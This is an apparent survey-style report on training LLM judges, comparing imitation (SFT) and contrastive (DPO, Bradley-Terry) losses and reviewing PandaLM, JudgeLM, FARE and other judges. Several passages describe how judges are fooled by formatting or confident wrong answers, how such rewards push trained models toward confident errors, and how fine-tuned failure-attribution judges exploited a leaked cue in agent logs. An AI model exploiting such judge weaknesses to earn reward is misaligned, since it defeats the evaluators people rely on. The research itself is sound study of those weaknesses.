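# Training LLM Judges by Imitation and by Contrast

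## LLM judges and their two kinds of training data

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates the output of other models. It might score a chatbot's answer from 1 to 5, or pick the better of two answers to the same question. Older automatic measures, such as BLEU, count the words that an output shares with a reference text, which is of little use for open questions with many good answers. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes how language models took over this work and were then used as judges in search and in the training of new models.

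Some LLM judges are general-purpose models with a suitable prompt, while others are trained further to judge, using two main kinds of data. In imitation training, the judge learns to reproduce judgments marked as correct. In contrastive training, it learns from pairs in which one item is better than the other. The items may be answers or judgments about answers. Researchers call training on either kind of pair "contrastive", although the two kinds teach a judge in different ways.

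### What a judge takes in and puts out

Suppose a user asks which number is larger, 0.9 or 0.11. Answer A reads "0.9 is larger." Answer B has the bold heading "Analysis summary" above the sentence "After careful calculation, 0.11 is undoubtedly greater than 0.9." Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) use these two numbers in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* to illustrate a dozen ways a judge can go wrong, and answer B combines several of them.

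In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) write a judge's input as a triple $x = (p, i, r)$, where $p$ is the evaluation protocol, which describes the task and lists the criteria, $i$ is the user's request, and $r$ is the answer or answers under evaluation. The output usually consists of a rationale, which is the written reasons, and a verdict, which is the final score or choice. In this report, "judgment" means the whole output, though many papers use the word for the verdict alone.

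For a single rating, $r$ holds one answer and the verdict is a score. A sound judge would give answer B a 1 out of 5. For a pairwise comparison, $r$ holds both answers and the verdict is which one is better. Ratings measure each answer on a scale but often produce ties. Comparisons can separate two close answers, but they don't show whether either is good. The order of the answers also affects comparisons, since many judges favor one position. A common remedy, which Li and colleagues describe, is to run the judge twice with the order swapped and record a tie if the verdicts disagree.

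The rationale usually comes before the verdict so that the judge can reason before deciding, but this order is not always better. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used judges to train small models and compared three formats: rationale first, verdict first, and verdict alone. Verdict first gave the best average result in 12 of 16 comparisons, most clearly with the weaker of two judges, though many of the gaps were no larger than the spread between repeated runs. The researchers suggest that poor rationales were making the weaker judge's verdicts worse, which cannot happen when the verdict is written first.

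A scalar reward model gives no rationale. It is a language model with a small extra output layer that turns a request and an answer into one number. To compare two answers, one scores each and sees which score is higher.

### Verdicts as measurements and as rewards

Developers use LLM judges to evaluate finished models and to train new ones. *MatrixReward* (2026) does both in one experiment. It used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to supply the rewards for training a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and then to score the results on four benchmarks. If the judge were biased toward long answers, for example, the bias would raise both the rewards and the benchmark scores, and readers couldn't detect it from either.

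Training of this kind is reinforcement learning: the model produces answers, receives a number for each, and shifts towards answers that earn more. Zhang and colleagues set out the usual way to get that number from a judge. A rubric lists criteria for the request, each with a weight $w_k$, and the judge returns a verdict $z_k$, true or false, on each criterion. The reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria as a share of all the positive weight:

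$$r(x,o) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{I}[z_k = \text{True}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

A rubric for the decimals question might give weight 5 to "names the larger number" and weight 2 to "gives a reason". Answer A earns 5/7, or about 0.71, because it is right but gives no reason. Answer B should earn 0. If the judge accepts "after careful calculation" as a reason, B earns 0.29. If the judge also accepts the claim about 0.11, B earns 1.0, and training pushes the model towards confident, well-formatted mistakes.

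More accurate verdicts do not always make better rewards. Zhang and colleagues replaced the true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, and the trained models scored higher on average in 10 of 16 comparisons. Yet with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, the ratings agreed less often with the reference labels in all four settings tested, though those labels were themselves judgments, decided by a majority vote of three stronger models. The models were trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same request. A model learns nothing from a group in which every answer earns the same reward. Ratings produced fewer such groups, which probably explains the higher scores.

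Some developers now train a single model to both answer and judge. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large Chinese models, reports that the models' developers stopped using scalar reward models for tasks that no rule or test case can check. Instead, the model being trained judges its own answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering.

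A judge's mistakes can carry over to models trained on its verdicts. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examines models that learned to refuse questions on which a judge had rejected their answers. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to the judge's verdicts, using only the model's internal activations from before training. Across 122 training runs, the classifier predicted which new questions the trained model would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.93 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

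### One question, three training records

Any training method needs a label marking answer A as better than answer B. A developer can build three records from that label and the two answers.

| Record | What the judge receives | What the training data add |
|---|---|---|
| A judgment to copy | The question, A and B | "0.9 is 0.90, which is more than 0.11, so A is right. Better answer: A." |
| Contrasting judgments | The question, A and B | Preferred: the judgment above. Rejected: "B is careful and clearly laid out. Better answer: B." |
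| Contrasting responses, for a scalar reward model | The question with A, and the question with B | The label "A is better than B", and no written judgment |

Wang and colleagues note that human datasets tend to contain verdicts without rationales, because written reasons cost too much to collect. Developers therefore ask a strong model for many judgments of the same input and check each verdict against the one in the dataset. For the baseline judges in *J4R* (2025), researchers drew 20 judgments per prompt from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and sorted them into correct and incorrect. They paired one correct judgment with one incorrect judgment for training by contrast, and used the correct judgment from each pair as an example to imitate. The check covers only the verdict, so a judgment that reaches the right answer for a bad reason passes.

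The labels "right" and "wrong" can also be imprecise. In *FairJudge* (2026), the preferred judgment comes from a stronger teacher, and the rejected one comes from the current version of the judge or from a weaker model. The teacher's judgment may sometimes be the wrong one.

Answer A is correct, short, plain and unemphatic, while answer B is wrong, longer, formatted and confident. Correctness is the deciding feature, the property that makes one answer better at the task. The other differences are surface cues, which don't affect the answer's quality. Whether a property is a surface cue depends on the request. A heading adds nothing to a comparison of two decimals, but someone who asks for a structured summary may want one.

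The deciding feature appears in the rationale of the copied judgment. It also appears in the pair of judgments, which marks an appeal to layout as a reason to reject a judgment. The bare label on the two answers doesn't identify the feature, so it fits "prefer the correct answer" and "prefer the shorter answer" equally well. Only other records, in which the correct answer is longer, can separate those rules.

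### Contrast in the responses and contrast in the judgments

Both meanings of "contrastive" appear in the literature. In *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) call their judge Con-J, after the contrasting judgments in its training data. Zhou and colleagues apply "contrastive learning" to scalar reward models, which write no judgments, and the contrast is instead between one good answer and several bad ones.

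Imitation training can also use contrasting responses. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Pythia-2.8b, to read a request with two candidate answers and output "A" or "B". Each pair appeared twice, once in each order, and the judge chose correctly 68.8% of the time on evaluation data. Although every example contained a better and a worse answer, the training only raised the probability of the correct letter. *OffsetBias* (2024) did the same on a larger scale, fine-tuning a judge on about 269,000 ordinary examples and 8,500 answer pairs designed to counter bias.

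Conversely, training data can contrast judgments without contrasting responses. Wang and colleagues train their judge partly on single ratings, where it receives one answer and the data pair a correct score for that answer with an incorrect one.

| Training | Two answers in the data? | Two judgments in the data? | What the loss compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of single ratings | No | No | Nothing |
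| Imitation of pairwise verdicts | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Scalar reward model | Yes | No | The scores of two answers |
| DPO on single ratings | No | Yes | The probabilities of two judgments |
| DPO on pairwise verdicts | Yes | Yes | The probabilities of two judgments |

DPO (direct preference optimization) is a loss, a number that training minimizes. Minimizing it widens the gap in probability between a preferred text and a rejected one. The last column describes only the loss. If a "contrastive" judge beats an imitation-trained one, the gain may come from better pairs of answers or from the comparative loss, and a trial that changes both cannot separate their effects. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem for scalar reward models by training with two losses, each with and without their specially built answers.

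### The two basic losses

Imitation training usually means supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Let $x$ be the judge's input and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ the judgment to copy, split into tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. The SFT loss, which Zhou and colleagues give as a sum over tokens, is, written out term by term,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\big[\log p(y_1 \mid x) + \log p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})\big]$$

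At each position, the judge gives some probability $p$ to the correct next token, based on the input and the tokens so far, and a lower $p$ adds more to the loss. Every token has the same weight, whether it belongs to the verdict or to a stock phrase in the rationale. If a rationale has 25 tokens, each with probability 0.8, and the one-token verdict after it has probability 0.5, the rationale contributes about 5.6 to the loss and the verdict about 0.7. The judge is still guessing between A and B, but that choice makes up only 11% of the loss. Wang and colleagues raise the same concern, that long rationales can dilute the signal from the few tokens that settle the verdict.

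Scalar reward models mostly use the Bradley-Terry loss, named after a statistical model of paired comparisons. Write $r(q,a)$ for the score of answer $a$ to question $q$, $a^+$ for the better answer and $a^-$ for the worse one. The model turns the difference in scores into a probability that the better answer wins:

$$P(a^+ \succ a^- \mid q) = \sigma\big(r(q,a^+) - r(q,a^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

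The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(q,a^+) - r(q,a^-)\big)$$

Suppose an untrained model scores the plain correct answer at 1 and the formatted wrong answer at 2. The probability for the correct answer is then 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. If training moves the scores to 3 and 1, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. The reason for the gap doesn't affect the loss either, so if most of the preferred answers in a dataset are long, a model can lower its loss by giving longer answers higher scores. Ye and colleagues describe this as a standard weakness of scalar models.

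The two losses are similar when the judge writes no rationale. Suppose a judge outputs only "A" or "B", with raw scores $z_A$ and $z_B$ for the two letters. If other tokens have negligible probability, then $p(A) = e^{z_A}/(e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}) = \sigma(z_A - z_B)$. When A is the right answer, the SFT loss becomes $-\log\sigma(z_A - z_B)$, which has the Bradley-Terry form. Raising the probability of the right letter necessarily lowers that of the wrong one, so the comparison is implicit in SFT. However, this judge takes both answers as input, while the usual scalar model scores each alone. That difference may matter little in practice, since Ye and colleagues trained scalar models of both kinds on three datasets and found no significant difference in accuracy. The resemblance ends when the judge writes a full rationale, because SFT then trains on the whole text and never uses a wrong judgment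 as a counterexample.

### Judgment bias and judgment error

A judge that prefers answer B is wrong, but it could be wrong for either of two reasons. Zhou and colleagues separate them with a formula. Let $Q(I, R_i)$ be the quality of response $R_i$ for instruction $I$. An ideal judge depends on quality alone:

$$J(I, \mathcal{R}, C) = f\big(\{Q(I,R_i)\}\big)$$

A real judge's verdict may also depend on $Z_i$, the task-irrelevant attributes of each response, and on $C$, the surrounding context. Judgment bias is a systematic shift in verdicts when $Z_i$ or $C$ changes while quality stays fixed. For example, a judge is biased towards formatting if it prefers "0.9 is larger" to "0.11 is larger" but changes its verdict when the wrong answer gains a bold heading. To test whether cues outside the answers could shift verdicts on their own, *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled responses as the work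 of an expert, a human or a language model, or dated them 1950 or 2025.

A judgment error occurs when a judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning ability to estimate $Q$ correctly. Zhou and colleagues give the example of two answers about the square root of 36. One says 6, because 6 times 6 is 36, and the other says 7, because 7 times 7 is 36. Since the answers match in length, tone and layout, a judge that prefers 7 has failed to check the multiplication rather than followed a surface cue. Some earlier benchmarks counted such cases as bias.

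A judge's explanation may not show whether a wrong verdict came from bias or from an inability to do the task. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge comparing two attempts to sort 9.01, 9.9 and 9.11 from largest to smallest. The judge picks the wrong list and credits it with "better formatting and accuracy", which could reflect a bias, an error or both. Running the judge again with the formatting removed and the claim unchanged gives better evidence. If the verdict is now right, the formatting was responsible, and if it is still wrong, the judge probably cannot order decimals. The bias sensitivity rate (BSR) of Zhou and colleagues instead measures the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong when researchers add a surface cue.

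Errors and biases differ in what causes the wrong verdict, but errors can be as regular as biases. A judge that knows little about one kind of fact may reject good answers to a whole class of questions. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* suggests that this regularity causes the harm when verdicts are used as rewards. When the researchers concentrated rejections on eight recognisable types of question, 87% of the training effect carried over to new questions, but when they spread the rejections over a random half of every type, only about 3% carried over to new questions that resembled the rejected ones.

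## Training a judge to imitate labelled judgments

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure for training a judge by imitation in three steps. Developers first collect requests, answers and judgments. Next, they write a prompt template that sets the task, such as choosing between two answers or grading one. Then they fine-tune a model on the formatted data with the SFT loss. Most of the important choices come in the first step, because the loss trains the judge to copy the collected judgments, including their mistakes.

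### Where the judgments come from

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) built PandaLM, one of the first judges of this kind, because they wanted a cheap local judge for choosing the training settings of chat models. They took requests from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions, and answers from five models of about 7 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 compared the answers in pairs. Each text to imitate contained a verdict ("1", "2" or "Tie"), a short reason and a reference answer. The researchers removed malformed judgments and any whose verdict changed when the two answers swapped places, then fine-tuned LLaMA on the remaining 300,000 examples.

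The swap filter needs no trusted labels, but it only catches position effects. A teacher that always prefers the longer answer gives the same verdict in both orders, so its judgments pass.

In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) used a stronger teacher, GPT-4, and answers from 11 models. They spent about $4,000 on 100,000 training judgments. They added copies of the examples with the two answers and their scores swapped, rather than discarding inconsistent pairs. In a small trial, this raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped from 73.5% to 78.9%, while agreement with GPT-4 barely changed. JudgeLM writes its scores before its reasons, so a user who needs only the scores can stop it there. Skipping the reasons cut the time to judge 5,000 pairs from 6 hours 40 minutes to 24 minutes.

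Huang and colleagues compare these two judges with two others from 2023, Auto-J and Prometheus. Prometheus was trained on GPT-4 judgments based on thousands of criteria.

| Judge | Starting model | Requests and answers | Source of labels | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | LLaMA | Alpaca requests, 5 models | GPT-3.5 | A choice between two answers |
| JudgeLM | Vicuna | Instruction datasets, 11 models | GPT-4 | Scores for two answers |
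| Auto-J | LLaMA 2 Chat | Human preference datasets | People | A choice, or a grade for one answer |
| Prometheus | LLaMA 2 Chat | Written by GPT-4 | GPT-4 | A grade for one answer |

When an input has a trusted label, developers can check each judgment against it and keep only those that match. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce AI Research base all the training of their FARE judges on this check. For each input, the current judge writes four judgments. The researchers keep one at random from those whose verdict matches the label, and drop the input if none match. They fine-tune the judge on the judgments they kept, then repeat the process with the updated judge and new inputs.

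This procedure, iterative rejection sampling, needs no teacher model after the start. A judge that copies a teacher is trained to continue the teacher's sentences, but in use it has to continue its own, which may be quite different. Training the judge on its own correct judgments avoids this mismatch.

The label check covers only the verdict, so it also passes judgments that are right by luck, which is common when there are only two possible verdicts. A judge that tosses a coin will be right at least once in four tries 94% of the time ($1 - 0.5^4$), so nearly every input stays in the training data. Xu and colleagues keep inputs where only some of the four judgments were correct, but in each round they train the judge on these last, after the inputs where all four were correct. For the smaller of their two judges, this order made little difference to pairwise verdicts but raised the score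 for locating errors in mathematical solutions from 53.4 to 58.0.

### How much of the loss falls on the verdict

Since SFT weighs every token equally, the verdict's share of the loss shrinks as the rationale grows. Suppose a judgment contains 57 tokens of template wording, such as "Both assistants address the question, but", each with a loss of 0.5. It also contains one verdict token, on which the judge is evenly split between A and B. That token's loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$, and its share of the total is

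$$\frac{0.69}{57 \times 0.5 + 0.69} = \frac{0.69}{29.19} \approx 2\%$$

Predicting the verdict perfectly would lower the total loss by 0.69. Lowering the loss on each template token from 0.50 to 0.488 would reduce the total by about the same amount. Early in training, a judge can therefore steadily reduce its loss by getting better at imitating the wording of judgments.

The verdict's share of the loss rises from 2% as the model learns the template wording, which is easy to learn. Once the wording's loss has fallen to 0.05 per token, an undecided verdict makes up 20% of the total, and at 0.01 per token it makes up 55%. Dilution should therefore be worst early in training and with rationales whose wording remains hard to predict. If a teacher could have phrased a point in several equally good ways, the tokens that express it keep a high loss however long training continues.

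When the rationale comes first, it has usually named the winner before the verdict, so the final letter is easy to predict. The token that decides the judgment may be the word "correct" or "wrong" in an earlier sentence about answer A, and giving extra weight to the final letter would miss it.

One remedy is to change the weights. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, survey many such schemes and give them a common form, which for a single example is

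$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Ordinary SFT sets every $w_t$ to 1. A method called SFTKey sets it to 0 throughout the rationale, so that only the answer counts.

Another remedy is to include examples with no rationale. Xu and colleagues strip the rationale from 40% of the examples for their 8-billion-parameter judge and from 60% for their 20-billion-parameter judge. The effect depends on how the training code averages the loss. With the numbers above, if 40% of the examples contain only the verdict and the code sums the loss over all tokens, the verdicts' share rises only from 2% to 4%. If the code first averages the loss within each example, so that a one-token example counts as much as a long one, the share is about 49%.

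There is little direct evidence that verdict-only examples help. Xu and colleagues tried proportions from 30% to 70% and found no steady trend for either judge, and they report no run without such examples. Another of their comparisons fits the dilution account better. Their larger judge starts from gpt-oss-20B, an OpenAI model that writes private reasoning before it answers. The judge averaged 76.2 across their benchmarks when this reasoning was removed from the verdict-only examples, compared with 74.7 when it was kept.

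A trained judge can also give its verdict without writing a rationale. The smaller FARE judge did better without one, averaging 69.2 instead of 66.0 on pairwise benchmarks. The larger one lost about half a point on those benchmarks and 11 points on finding errors in mathematical steps, perhaps because its starting model relied heavily on reasoning first. In JudgeLM, agreement with GPT-4 was almost the same whether the judge gave scores first (75.9%) or reasons first (75.5%). The written reasons seem to contribute little to the verdict, at least for small judges.

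### Fine-tuned judges as task-specific classifiers

If the reasons contribute little, a model that cannot write reasons should judge about as well as one that can. Huang and colleagues tested this by training three judges on each of the four datasets in the table above. The first was a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model that wrote its judgments as text. The second was the same Vicuna model with a new output layer that produced only a class or a number. The third was a classifier about 20 times smaller than Vicuna, based on DeBERTa, an older type of language model that reads text but does not generate it. The two Vicuna judges used the same prompt and training settings.

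| Model | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, writing judgments | 82.4% | 72.4% | 47.6% | 0.826 |
| Vicuna, classifying | 82.2% | 70.9% | 46.8% | 0.846 |
| DeBERTa, classifying | 81.3% | 72.3% | 31.7% | 0.835 |
| GPT-4, not trained on these data | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.742 |

The ability to generate text improved accuracy very little. DeBERTa clearly fell behind only on Auto-J's test, where many inputs exceed the 512 tokens it can read. On PandaLM's test, however, its F1 score was 51.8, against 60.8 for the generative judge, which suggests that DeBERTa had more trouble with the rarer verdicts than its accuracy would indicate.

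The three judges also graded individual cases similarly. On the Prometheus test, their grades correlated with one another at 0.95 or higher, but they correlated with GPT-4's at only about 0.63. Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on a single task turns a language model into a task-specific classifier that is overfitted to its training data.

Three models that had learned the same labels well would be expected to agree closely, so their high agreement doesn't show that they learned anything shallow. Stronger evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who ran each of the four released judges on the others' test sets, with small changes to the prompts.

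| Released judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.398 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.417 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.614 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.864 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.742 |

These judges fail worst when the task differs from the one they were trained on. Prometheus had learned to grade one answer at a time. When it had to choose between two, its accuracy on JudgeLM's test was lower than random choice among three verdicts would give. When the researchers had it grade each answer separately and compared the grades, it reached 54.2%. JudgeLM and PandaLM had the opposite problem and graded single answers poorly.

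Accuracy falls less when the dataset changes but the task stays the same. JudgeLM scores 14 points lower on PandaLM's test than on its own, but PandaLM's test is also harder for GPT-4, and JudgeLM's gap to GPT-4 grows from 2 points to 8. Auto-J beats PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. Auto-J may generalize best of the four because it trained on both choices and single grades, though it is also larger than JudgeLM and PandaLM and starts from a different model.

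The four judges, all trained on single exchanges, did worse on conversations with several turns. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of these longer conversations, they scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4. They also scored below chance on most tests where the wrong answer was more polished than the right one.

Huang and colleagues also claim that these judges no longer follow instructions in the prompt. Some of their evidence is good. When they asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before giving a verdict, both kept to their old output format. When they told Auto-J to look specifically for factual errors, its accuracy on question answering was 58.3%, compared with 59.6% with its ordinary prompt. But on a safety benchmark the specific prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%, so it had not lost the ability altogether. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's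 accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1%, but it also lowered GPT-4's by 11 points.

Zhu and colleagues found a smaller version of the same rigidity in their JudgeLM experiments. A judge trained without reference answers agreed with GPT-4 on 75.9% of verdicts when it ran without them, but on only 73.1% when it was given them. A judge trained and run with references reached 80.2%. The researchers fixed this by randomly dropping the reference during training, after which a single judge scored 76.9% without references and 80.4% with them. This fix changed the data but not the loss, which suggests that part of the overfitting came from showing each judge only one format.

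A fine-tuned judge's probabilities still carry some information about when a case is unlike its training data. Huang and colleagues measured a judge's uncertainty as the spread of its next-token probabilities, averaged over the judgment. On the safety benchmark, JudgeLM was right on 95.1% of the half of cases with the lowest uncertainty, compared with 82.5% of a random half. They then subtracted the starting model's uncertainty from this measure and sent the more uncertain half of each test set to GPT-4. This raised average accuracy over four test sets from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to the 78.9% achieved by using GPT-4 for everything.

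### A cue that gave away the answer

The experiments on the 2023 judges show that the judges overfit, but don't identify what they overfit to. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) identified a cue and disturbed it. Failure attribution means reading the log of an AI agent that failed at a task and naming the step where it went wrong. The logs come from ALFAgent, which plays a text game about household chores. Each of the 311 runs has 30 steps, and the benchmark's creators injected one error into each run. In one run, the agent declares a book ready to be placed before it has found one. Spotting this should require comparing that step with an earlier one, where the agent looked for the book and found nothing.

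The benchmark's creators injected each error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run resume. The log of the resumed steps contains actions and observations but no written reasoning. In 310 of the 311 runs (99.7%), the error is therefore at the last step with reasoning, so anyone can locate it by picking that step without reading the text.

Xu and Gao fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, to output the number of the faulty step. They trained each model twice with different random seeds and tested it on tasks it had not seen in training. All four resulting judges scored 99.7% or 100%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1, which had no such training.

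To disrupt the cue, the researchers filled the empty reasoning fields after the error with plausible sentences about the task. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote these sentences without being told which step was the error. The original text stayed as it was, so the correct answer did not change. The fine-tuned judges' scores fell by between 31 and 99 points.

| Version of the log | Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Qwen3-8B, before | GPT-4.1 |
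|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7–100% | 99.7% | 51.4% | 58.8% |
| Task-related reasoning added after the error | 0.6–2.3% | 64.0–68.8% | 46.9% | 54.7% |
| Generic sentence added after the error | 40.5–70.4% | 86.5–98.4% | 50.5% | 61.1% |
| Generic sentence added before the error | 100% | 99.7% | 53.1% | Not run |

Several controls rule out the explanation that extra text confuses any judge. With the same additions, Qwen3-8B lost only 4.5 points before fine-tuning, and the two commercial models that Xu and Gao tested, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, lost 4.2 and 9.0 points. The fine-tuned judges lost 1 to 59 points when a generic sentence came after the error, but none when it came before, where it leaves the end of the reasoning unchanged. Rewording the error did not hurt them either.

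The judges had not learned the simple rule "pick the last step with reasoning". The added text extended the reasoning to step 30, but at most 8.4% of the answers moved there. Nearly all the other lost answers landed between the error and the end. The judges depended on the cue in a more complicated way, which a test that counted only answers at step 30 would have missed.

The larger judges also learned something besides the cue, since with the cue disturbed they still scored 64% to 69%, well above the 46.9% of the same model before fine-tuning. They may not have learned the cross-checking that the task calls for. Xu and Gao also trained a simple word-counting classifier that looked at each step alone, and it found the error in every original run and in 91% of the runs with added reasoning. The wording of the injected errors is apparently distinctive too, either because the text states the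 mistake openly or because it carries traces of the injection. The audit does not show which. On a second agent system, smolagents, the same kind of classifier found the error in 95% of runs from the written reasoning alone. The audit covers three benchmarks, but Xu and Gao fine-tuned judges and disturbed cues only on ALFAgent, where all the errors came from one injection procedure.

The training computed the loss on the answer tokens only, so all of the signal went to the verdict and dilution did not cause this failure. The training labels were correct, so filtering them would not have helped either. The labels fitted both "find the step that contradicts the others" and "find where the reasoning stops", and training the judges to imitate them did not favour the harder rule.

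### Filtered imitation at a larger scale

The 2023 judges each learned from one narrow dataset, and Xu and Gao trained theirs on 311 runs of one agent. Xu and colleagues kept the SFT loss but trained FARE on a broader set of 2.5 million examples. FARE learns five tasks: choosing between two answers, finding the faulty step in a solution, checking an answer with a reference, checking it without one, and giving a single rating. The examples cover mathematics, code, safety, chat and the use of software tools. About 1.4 million come from existing datasets. For the rest, the researchers either introduced errors into correct tool calls or had 12 models answer questions with known solutions and sorted the answers into right and wrong.

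The most informative comparison is between each judge and the model it started from. The smaller judge started from a version of Qwen3-8B that had already been trained to imitate one round of correct judgments from a larger model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | 8B: start → FARE | 20B: start → FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | Hard reasoning, two answers | 48.3 → 55.7 | 59.4 → 64.3 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench | More varied reasoning, two answers | 40.6 → 51.1 | 50.5 → 57.1 |
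| PPE Correctness | Answers that are objectively right or wrong | 60.5 → 63.8 | 71.7 → 74.4 |
| RM-Bench | Subtle errors amid differences in style | 78.1 → 79.2 | 89.9 → 90.5 |
| When2Call | When to use a tool | 59.7 → 80.3 | 61.3 → 76.7 |
| ProcessBench | Locating errors in mathematical solutions | 38.3 → 63.5 | 73.9 → 84.4 |

Both judges improved on every benchmark, which is evidence against the view that imitation always produces a narrow classifier. They also became less sensitive to the order of the answers, with average consistency rising from 72.6% to 82.3% for the smaller judge and from 77.8% to 82.9% for the larger. But the gains varied widely across benchmarks. One of the two largest was on When2Call, which shares a source with some of the preference pairs in the training data. The smallest was on RM-Bench, which deals most directly with surface cues.

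The larger FARE judge also outperformed its starting model in practical use. Choosing from ten answers by Llama-3.1-8B to each of a set of difficult mathematics problems, it picked a right answer 49.9% of the time, compared with 29.8% for the starting model with the same prompt. A perfect judge would have reached 53.5%. Here too, the training data draw on the same collection of problems as the test, although the researchers tried to remove overlapping text. The larger judge also scored 11.7 points higher than its starting model at judging the quality of software tests, which none of the listed training sources seems to cover.

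Xu and colleagues also present FARE as a rival to judges trained by reinforcement learning. The smaller FARE judge scores 55.7 on JudgeBench, ahead of J1-8B at 42.0 and RM-R1-14B at 46.9, but its starting model was already ahead of both at 48.3. The larger FARE judge scores 64.3 against 60.0 for J1-70B, and its starting model was already within a point of J1-70B. The researchers did not run reinforcement learning or DPO on the same 2.5 million examples, so the scores show that filtered imitation can produce a strong judge, but not whether another loss would have produced a better one.

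### Whether imitation teaches only form

Imitation partly teaches a judge to answer in the right format. Before fine-tuning, Vicuna-13B did not produce a pair of scores for 77% of the questions in JudgeLM's validation set. After fine-tuning, the JudgeLM judges always did. But format doesn't explain all of the gains. The 7-billion-parameter JudgeLM agreed with GPT-4 on 75.9% of verdicts when trained on 3,500 examples, and on 83.7% when trained on 100,000. The additional examples taught it more about GPT-4's preferences, whatever those preferences are based on.

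Researchers have had the same argument about models that solve problems step by step, and Yu and colleagues collect the evidence from both sides. As evidence that SFT teaches form, they cite Yang and colleagues, who substantially improved a model's reasoning with just ten examples whose content they had corrupted. Since the examples helped despite their wrong content, the model probably learned a layout and a habit of writing out steps. Models trained only on the shortest correct solutions also failed to learn to backtrack from dead ends, while models trained by reinforcement learning (RL) did learn this. Chu and colleagues, who summed up their results as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", found that performance on unfamiliar versions of a card game and a navigation task kept falling as SFT went on.

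However, several groups found that SFT increases the number of problems a model can solve in at least one of many attempts, which a change of format alone should not do. Yao and colleagues found that models trained on written reasoning could combine simple skills to solve problems more complex than any in training. Lin and colleagues found that SFT on written reasoning could generalize even better than reinforcement learning when the prompts were varied enough. The survey itself suggests that poor generalization may come from unfavourable training conditions rather than from SFT. It lists the favourable conditions as long written reasoning, enough training, good data and a strong starting model.

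Researchers disagree about how much training is enough. Ren and colleagues saw performance on unfamiliar tasks fall at first and then recover as training continued, while Jin and colleagues saw it rise and then fall. Yu and colleagues suggest that differences in the tasks may explain this. Someone who stopped training at the low point Ren and colleagues saw, or continued past the peak Jin and colleagues saw, would conclude that SFT memorizes.

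These studies concern models that answer questions, so they apply to judges only by analogy. The analogy fits the contrast between the older judges and FARE. PandaLM had one task and one prompt template, while Xu and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each of FARE's source datasets and started from much stronger models. But FARE's rationales are short by design, and many of its examples have none, so its ability to generalize cannot come from long written reasoning. Xu and colleagues also changed the starting model, the amount of data, the range of tasks and the source of the judgments all at once, and their experiments do not show which of these changes mattered most.

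## Training a judge on pairs of right and wrong judgments

Developers who filter judgments for imitation training discard those with wrong verdicts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses these wrong judgments by pairing each one with a right judgment of the same input. Con-J and SFR-Judge, two judges published in 2025, learned this way and did better than versions trained on right judgments alone. Part of the gain comes from contrast making a judge ignore the wording that right and wrong judgments share, which is a common explanation, but this cannot account for all of it.

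### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the usual goal of reinforcement learning for language models: earn a high reward without moving far from a starting model. For a judge, let $x$ be the input, $y$ a judgment and $r(x,y)$ its reward. Let $p$ be the judge in training and $p_0$ a frozen copy of the model it started from, known as the reference model. The goal is to find the $p$ that maximizes

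$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

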